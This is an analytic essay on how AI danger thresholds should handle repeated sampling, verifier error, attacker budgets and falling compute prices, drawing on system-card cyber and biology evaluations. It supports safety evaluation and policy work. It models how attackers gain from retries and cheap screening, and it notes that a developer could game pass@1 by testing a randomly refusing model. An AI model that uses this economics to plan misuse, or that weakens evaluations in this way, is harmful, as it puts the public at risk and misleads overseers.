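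OpenAI's more recent cards address part of the criticism by stating indicative thresholds for the biology tests and explaining where the numbers come from. For example, the threshold for a set of questions about errors in laboratory procedures is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts for three of the newest biology tests and described its thresholds for them as preliminary. After GPT-6 Astra scored above the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High.

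The cards still do not make clear what a low score proves. In August, OpenAI wrote that it tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but later in the same document it described its evaluations as a lower bound, since further training, longer attempts or better tools could bring out more capability. The second description is safer because maximum effort is the highest setting in the product, and an attacker can still make more attempts.

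OpenAI's method of combining tests had a similar weakness. In August, it used three tests for the highest biology level and decided by majority. Once two results were below their thresholds, it skipped the third test because the result could not change the outcome. One of those two results came from the protein-binding test, which OpenAI soon retired as flawed.

OpenAI had stronger evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked Critical cyber capability. It ran research campaigns lasting several days against real, well-defended software, with many parallel lines of investigation and automatic checks on each claimed exploit. Sol found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete attack of the required severity. Because the test combined a large budget with a good verifier, this failure is stronger evidence than failure after a few short attempts would be. OpenAI then extended the conclusion to two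 smaller GPT-5.6 models because they did worse on other cyber tests.

### What the rules require

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to drawing out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could in each risk scenario. The Code lists methods such as extra computing power during the test, better tools and fine-tuning. Companies should also give evaluators enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

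Under this standard, the more freely an attacker could retry, the more attempts evaluators should give the model. They still have to estimate what a realistic attacker could do, and two companies acting in good faith could settle on very different numbers of attempts.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law uses a training compute figure, 10^26 operations, to determine which models it covers. A developer could comply by scoring either single attempts or pass@100, provided it described its approach honestly and kept to it.

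### GPT-6 Astra and the thresholds that remain

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The company had announced four weeks earlier that it could not rule out this level, and the system card confirms the classification. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

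Part of the evidence came from long supervised runs. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. They gave it the source code and standard tools but suggested no ideas. It could direct up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had an exploit that escaped the browser's protective sandbox, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it gained higher privileges within 12 hours.

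OpenAI gives no success rate for these runs. One success per target was enough to show that Astra could do it, which is all that a threshold based on what a model "can" do requires. Counting each run as one attempt also understates the sampling involved, since 64 helpers working for a day can try many approaches within a single run and discard the failures.

Irregular's tests suggested more limited capabilities. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, including some with unknown flaws in browsers and phones, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Differences in the targets, the time allowed and the number of helpers may explain the disagreement. OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for Critical based on Irregular's results alone.

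Later evidence supports the classification. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range before a technical fault stopped the twelfth. Constantin reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately after GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the same range.

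Because of the classification, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored all its tool use inside the company and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Before the release, OpenAI also said it would initially limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

A higher k could not have changed Astra's Critical rating for cyber abilities, since extra attempts can only add successes and the framework has no higher cyber level. This settles the pass@k debate in practice for those abilities, and the remaining questions are about safeguards.

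The debate still matters when a model is judged to be below a threshold, because that judgment rests on the tasks it failed. Astra remains below OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, partly because of its score on 41 real bugs from the company's own research, of which it resolved 78%. More attempts might well raise that figure, and a researcher can often test whether a proposed fix works.

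Astra is also below the Critical level in biology, but pass@k fits the biology tests less well because they measure how closely a model's predictions match laboratory results. Someone could generate a hundred sets of predictions, but would need those same results to choose the best set.

The question also applies to smaller, less capable models. GPT-5.6 Luna failed five of 13 practice networks in August, but its result on each of those five is compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. An attacker who can afford to retry may prefer a cheap model that works one time in ten to an expensive one that works every time. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer notice and block repeated attempts, so evaluators have more reason to take a rare success seriously.

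## How a sampling budget can enter a danger threshold

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model solves a dangerous task in 0.5% of attempts. Whether that is alarming depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, whether he can recognise a success, and what happens to him if he fails. An attacker who can try thousands of times, check each result immediately and fail without consequences is almost certain to succeed, while one who gets a single attempt has a 0.5% chance.

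Pass@k accounts only for the number of attempts. It assumes that attackers recognize every success and that a failed attempt has no consequences for them beyond the resources it uses. A small extension of the formula removes both assumptions.

### One formula for bad checks and for getting caught

Imagine that an attacker generates candidate solutions one at a time, checks each with a verifier, and acts on the first that passes. Let f be the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, and assume for now that it accepts every correct one. With probability p, a candidate is correct and the attacker acts on it. With probability (1 − p)f, it is wrong but passes, so he acts on it anyway. Otherwise he discards it and tries again from the same position as before. The discarded candidates change nothing, so the chance that the search ends in success is

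p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 0.5% and f at 2%, this is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0199), or about 20%.

The same formula describes an attacker who recognises success immediately but risks discovery. If each failure carries a 2% chance of being caught, he succeeds before he is caught about 20% of the time. More attempts do not raise the success rate above 20% in this case or the previous one.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a general version that includes a limit on attempts. With k attempts, the chance of success is the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that any one attempt ends the search. The table shows the results for p = 0.5%.

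| Attempts allowed | f = 0 (ordinary pass@k) | f = 0.1% | f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 38% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 83% | 20% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 83% | 20% |

A 2% error rate hardly matters over ten attempts, but it removes more than half the benefit of a hundred.

Even with unlimited attempts, the odds of success can't exceed the single-attempt odds divided by f, the share of wrong candidates the verifier accepts. A verifier with f = 2% can therefore multiply the odds by at most 50. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, the attacker reaches even odds only if the verifier accepts at most about one in a million wrong candidates. The case for scoring base models at a large k depends on such rare successes, so it also depends on nearly perfect checking.

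Both readings of the formula are simplifications. Defenders may become more alert after several failures, which lowers the attacker's chances, or the attacker may move on to another target, which raises them. The verifier ceiling also assumes that acting on a wrong candidate ends the effort. If the attacker can find out that a candidate failed and try another, he loses time and money with each mistake, but his chance of success can still exceed 20%.

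### How often verifiers are wrong

Programming offers the best measurements, because researchers can compare a weak check with a much stronger one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and far larger sets of tests to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, even an unlimited number of attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

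They also assigned a penalty to acting on a wrong program. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, although the attempts themselves were free. An attacker faces a similar calculation. If his ceiling is 20%, acting on an accepted candidate is worthwhile on average only if a failure harms him less than a quarter as much as a success would benefit him.

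The low limits arise because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so a task still unsolved after many is probably hard, and a candidate that finally passes is more likely to be a false positive. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirms this in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, those that had taken more attempts to get were more often wrong. Language models doing the same rechecking underestimated the problem. An evaluator who sees one success in a thousand attempts therefore has good reason to inspect it by hand.

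False-positive rates also vary with the model that produces the candidates. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Despite appearances, this is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. An evaluator who measures f on last year's model may therefore underestimate it for this year's.

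Repeating a weak check doesn't always help, because the repeated checks tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to MATH500 problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing a single judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut false acceptances by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

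Verifiers also reject correct candidates, which matters most to someone with few attempts. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, filtering a single attempt through a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### Software exploits and biology

Attackers can check many software attacks by running them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic had the model search for unknown flaws in widely used programs. A standard tool reports when a program misuses memory, and the team had not yet found a false positive among the flaws the tool confirmed. For this part of the work, f is close to zero, so extra attempts are worth nearly as much as pass@k implies.

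In the same search, a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The cost to an attacker who wants such a flaw is therefore much closer to $20,000 than to $50.

Carlini and colleagues also report an ability that was rare in one model before it became common in a later one. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, turned known browser flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 would have scored near zero on a single attempt, but pass@k at a few hundred attempts would have shown that the ability had begun to appear.

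Even in software, only part of the work can be checked automatically. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but not that it is useful to an attacker. Anthropic used another copy of the model to screen out trivial reports, then paid security professionals to review the serious ones.

Biology offers much less feedback, because the decisive check may be laboratory work that takes weeks, money and skill. A failed attempt also may not show whether the instructions were wrong or the person followed them badly. If someone could carry out a correct procedure only one time in five, a model with p = 0.5% would give them a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects extra compute during use to help most where people can verify a solution objectively.

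The contrast could narrow, since the GPQA result shows that combining several models' judgments can make checking somewhat more reliable, at least on science questions with known answers. For a biological threshold, testing how well available models can tell good answers from bad may be more informative than increasing k.

### What $10,000 buys

The cost of checking outputs can matter more than the cost of generating them. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 and a model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts. If an attempt costs $50 and success is obvious, he can make 200 attempts, and his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. If each output also needs a $2,000 test, an attempt costs $2,050, so he can afford only four and his chance falls to 2%.

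The table adds two variations. In one, each failure carries a 2% risk of discovery. In the other, the attacker has a free but imperfect check, with f = 2%, and pays for the $2,000 test only when a candidate passes the check. The last column gives the single-attempt success rate at which the attacker's overall chance of success reaches 10%.

| Attacker's situation | Chance of success at p = 0.5% | p that would give a 10% chance |
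|---|---|---|
| $50 an attempt, success obvious, failures harmless | 63% | 0.05% |
| The same, but a 2% risk of discovery per failure | 20% | 0.22% |
| $50 an attempt plus a $2,000 test of every candidate | 2% | 2.6% |
| The same, with a free first check that has f = 2% | 37% | 0.11% |

The model scores 0.5% on pass@1, so it would fall below a 10% threshold in all four cases. That result is reasonable only for the attacker who has to test every candidate. Even for him, the threshold is lenient, because a model just below it would give him a 34% chance of success in four attempts. The same model would make the attacker with 200 attempts almost certain to succeed.

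The last row shows why evaluators should not treat expensive testing as a reliable barrier. If an attacker has to act on the first candidate that passes a check that is wrong 2% of the time, he has a one-in-five chance of success. If the same check never discards a correct candidate, using it as a filter before a decisive test removes about 98% of the wrong ones and raises his chance from 2% to 37%. To estimate k for a biological or other physical task, an evaluator therefore has to know what an attacker can screen cheaply as well as what the final test costs.

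### What falling prices change

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the posted price per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall during the first half of 2026. Zhu could not establish a fall in the price per completed task. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), with data up to October 2026, estimates that the quality-adjusted price fell by 71% a year.

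Other researchers track the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, which is closer to what an attacker would look for. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that matching the abilities of leading models from 2 to 12 months earlier now costs about a fifth as much per token.

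If the price of an attempt falls 40% from $50, the attacker with $10,000 can make 333 attempts, and his chance of success rises from 63% to 81%. His chance rises to 97% if the price falls 71%, and to over 99.9% if it falls 90%. The attacker who must also pay for a $2,000 test each time still gets only four attempts and a 2% chance. Even if the model were free, he could afford only five. Cheaper attempts also do little for an attacker whose chance is already close to the 20% ceiling set by the risk of discovery.

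Most of the fall in prices comes from new models. Zhu found that the posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. An attacker usually gets cheaper attempts by switching to a newer model, which has its own success rate and should have its own evaluation. A developer therefore cannot assume that the price of the model it has just tested will follow the market-wide trend. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, so falling prices do not make every attempt cheap.

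### Ways to write the threshold

A developer could build the number of attempts into a threshold in several ways. The table applies some of them to the same model, with p = 0.5%, on two tasks, the exploit that tests itself and the candidate that needs a $2,000 test. The last column gives the results for both tasks, in that order, if attempts become ten times cheaper.

| Trigger for stronger safeguards | Exploit at $50 an attempt | Candidate with a $2,000 test | After a tenfold price fall |
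|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 above 10% | Not met (0.5%) | Not met (0.5%) | No change |
| pass@1 above 1%, a tenfold margin | Not met (0.5%) | Not met (0.5%) | No change |
| pass@100 above 10% | Met (39%) | Met (39%) | No change |
| Chance above 10% for an attacker with $10,000 | Met (63%) | Not met (2%) | Over 99.9%; 2% |
| More than 5 successes among 500 such attackers | Met (about 320) | Met (about 10) | About 500; about 10 |

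**A margin on pass@1** is the option closest to current practice. OpenAI already treats some single-attempt scores as warning signs well before it concludes that a model is dangerous. But to cover an attacker who can make k attempts, a developer has to divide the trigger by roughly k, so the tenfold margin in the table is far too small for the exploit. A 200-fold margin would be enough, but it would lower the trigger to 0.05%. By the zero-success bound, showing that a model is below that level takes about 6,000 failures in a row, so the developer would still have to sample repeatedly.

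A developer could lower pass@1 without removing the ability, for example by testing a version that refuses at random. As sampling gets cheaper, the safety margin gradually shrinks even though the score stays the same.

A threshold can use **pass@k at a fixed k**, as OpenAI does when it counts any success in 16 attempts on its practice networks. Everyone can see the rule, and results are comparable if the other settings match. But k stays the same for every task, even though attackers can check more candidates on some tasks than on others. In the table, pass@100 triggers safeguards for a task on which an attacker with $10,000 could check only four candidates.

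A low temperature or a tight token limit can also easily lower the score. Zhou recommends reporting results at several values of k, from 1 to 256, because of pass@k inversion. As attempts become cheaper, a fixed k gradually becomes outdated unless someone revises it on a schedule.

**The evaluator can base the number of attempts, k, on the attacker's budget.** Wei and colleagues took this approach by giving a simulated attacker eight hours on one processor, and it fits the EU Code's requirement to match realistic attackers. It is the only rule in the table that separates the two tasks correctly. It also adjusts to falling prices if the evaluator recalculates k.

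The weak point is the choice of attacker. A developer could assume a small budget, an expensive check or the highest list price, and each assumption would look reasonable. An outside body could reduce this freedom by publishing standard attacker profiles. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing five-level scale, from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies, and the outside body could set a budget for each level.

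Ord raises a deeper problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. By his rule of thumb, each order of magnitude of extra compute during use is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pretraining compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual compute might therefore perform like one trained with nearly 10^27, although he notes that many current methods stop improving well before that. Lawmakers could also count the compute spent during use, but the threshold would then depend partly on what people do with a model.

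A threshold based on an attacker's budget has the same difficulty, because a published model could cross it years after release as sampling gets cheaper, without any change to its weights. This is awkward for a rule, but it may describe the risk accurately. A developer that plans to publish weights could evaluate the model with the number of attempts it expects attackers to be able to afford several years later.

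AISI recommends reporting capability as a curve of success against compute, and Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish what their tests cost. Readers can then apply their own assumptions about attackers. If evaluators measure compute in tokens and list the cost of checking separately, falling prices change only the conversion from tokens to money. AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, large enough that more compute no longer lets the model complete harder tasks.

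Someone has to choose which point on the curve triggers the threshold. A developer could look at the results first and then argue for a budget just below the point where the model becomes dangerous. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) study the statistical side of this problem in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*. An error margin that is valid for one budget is not guaranteed to hold for a budget chosen after seeing the whole curve, so the margins have to hold for all budgets at once.

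Guaranteeing the accuracy of a whole pass@k curve is expensive. For 100 questions and 64 budgets, 6,400 answers are enough for an unbiased estimate of every point. But a standard design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee that the whole curve is accurate to within about three percentage points at 95% confidence. Sarkar and Baichoo's more efficient method used 79,133 in one study, which would cost about $4 million at $50 an attempt. A developer can avoid most of this expense by committing to a few budgets before the test, each matched to a type of attacker, and publishing the rest of the curve as an estimate.

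**Expected successes across all users.** A low success rate can matter if enough people try. If 5,000 people each make one attempt with a 0.5% chance of success, an average of 25 will succeed. Murray and colleagues build their risk models this way, using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the resulting harm. They criticise capability thresholds for not measuring risk, which means nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. That reduction can be calculated from expected successes. For example, a filter that stops 95% of those 5,000 attempts lowers the expected number from 25 to 1.25.

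Jones and colleagues combined small risks across many requests in a similar way, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies the same reasoning to refusals. Models that looked similar after a few samples per prompt had clearly different failure rates after many, and those rates can be converted into expected incidents under sustained use.

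The number of attackers is the hardest input to estimate and the easiest to manipulate. In a study with nine security experts, Murray and colleagues found much more disagreement about quantities, such as the number of attackers and their attempts, than about probabilities. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. If attempts became cheaper, each attacker could try more often and more people could afford to try. A popular model would also score worse than an equally capable one that few people use, which makes sense for managing risk but not for comparing abilities.

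### The objections from unlimited attempts and from ordinary use

Critics of pass@k object that a large enough k makes any model look dangerous, because pass@k approaches 100% whenever the chance of success on a single attempt is above zero. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@1 is the average of Cover@τ over τ from 0 to 1, and pass@k is a weighted average that gives more weight to low values of τ as k grows. At k = 200, about 87% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1%. On mathematics problems unlike those in training, the starting model solved 14.9% in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After GRPO training, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

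A minimum success rate would stop evaluators from counting extremely rare successes, but someone still has to choose it. For a hazard evaluation, the natural basis is the number of attempts an attacker can make. If he can make 200, a success rate of 0.5% matters, but a rate of one in a million does not.

Counting the cost of attempts therefore resolves much of the objection. If each attempt succeeds one time in a million and costs $50, a million attempts would cost about $50 million and have a 63% chance of at least one success. The verifier and the risk of discovery also limit attackers, whatever their budget. Evaluators can also run an older, widely available model, or a conventional search tool, with the same budget. If either does equally well, the new model has added little to what attackers could already do, however high its pass@k.

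The opposite objection is that pass@1 is the realistic measure because people normally use a model's first answer. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what it means to be capable. Pass@1 is a good measure of how well a model serves a typical user, but danger thresholds exist mainly because of untypical users, who may keep trying for as long as it is worthwhile. Thousands of people making one attempt each also has about the same result for society as one person making thousands of attempts.

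The objection is right about attackers who cannot tell a success from a failure. They accept every result, so f = 1 and p / (p + (1 − p)f) reduces to p. The same is true if the first failure always exposes the attacker. Pass@1 is the right score for these attackers, whatever their budget. When f = 0, the ceiling is 100% and only the sampling budget limits an attacker, which supports using pass@k. Most real attackers fall between these extremes, so a threshold that specifies k without an estimate of f is incomplete.
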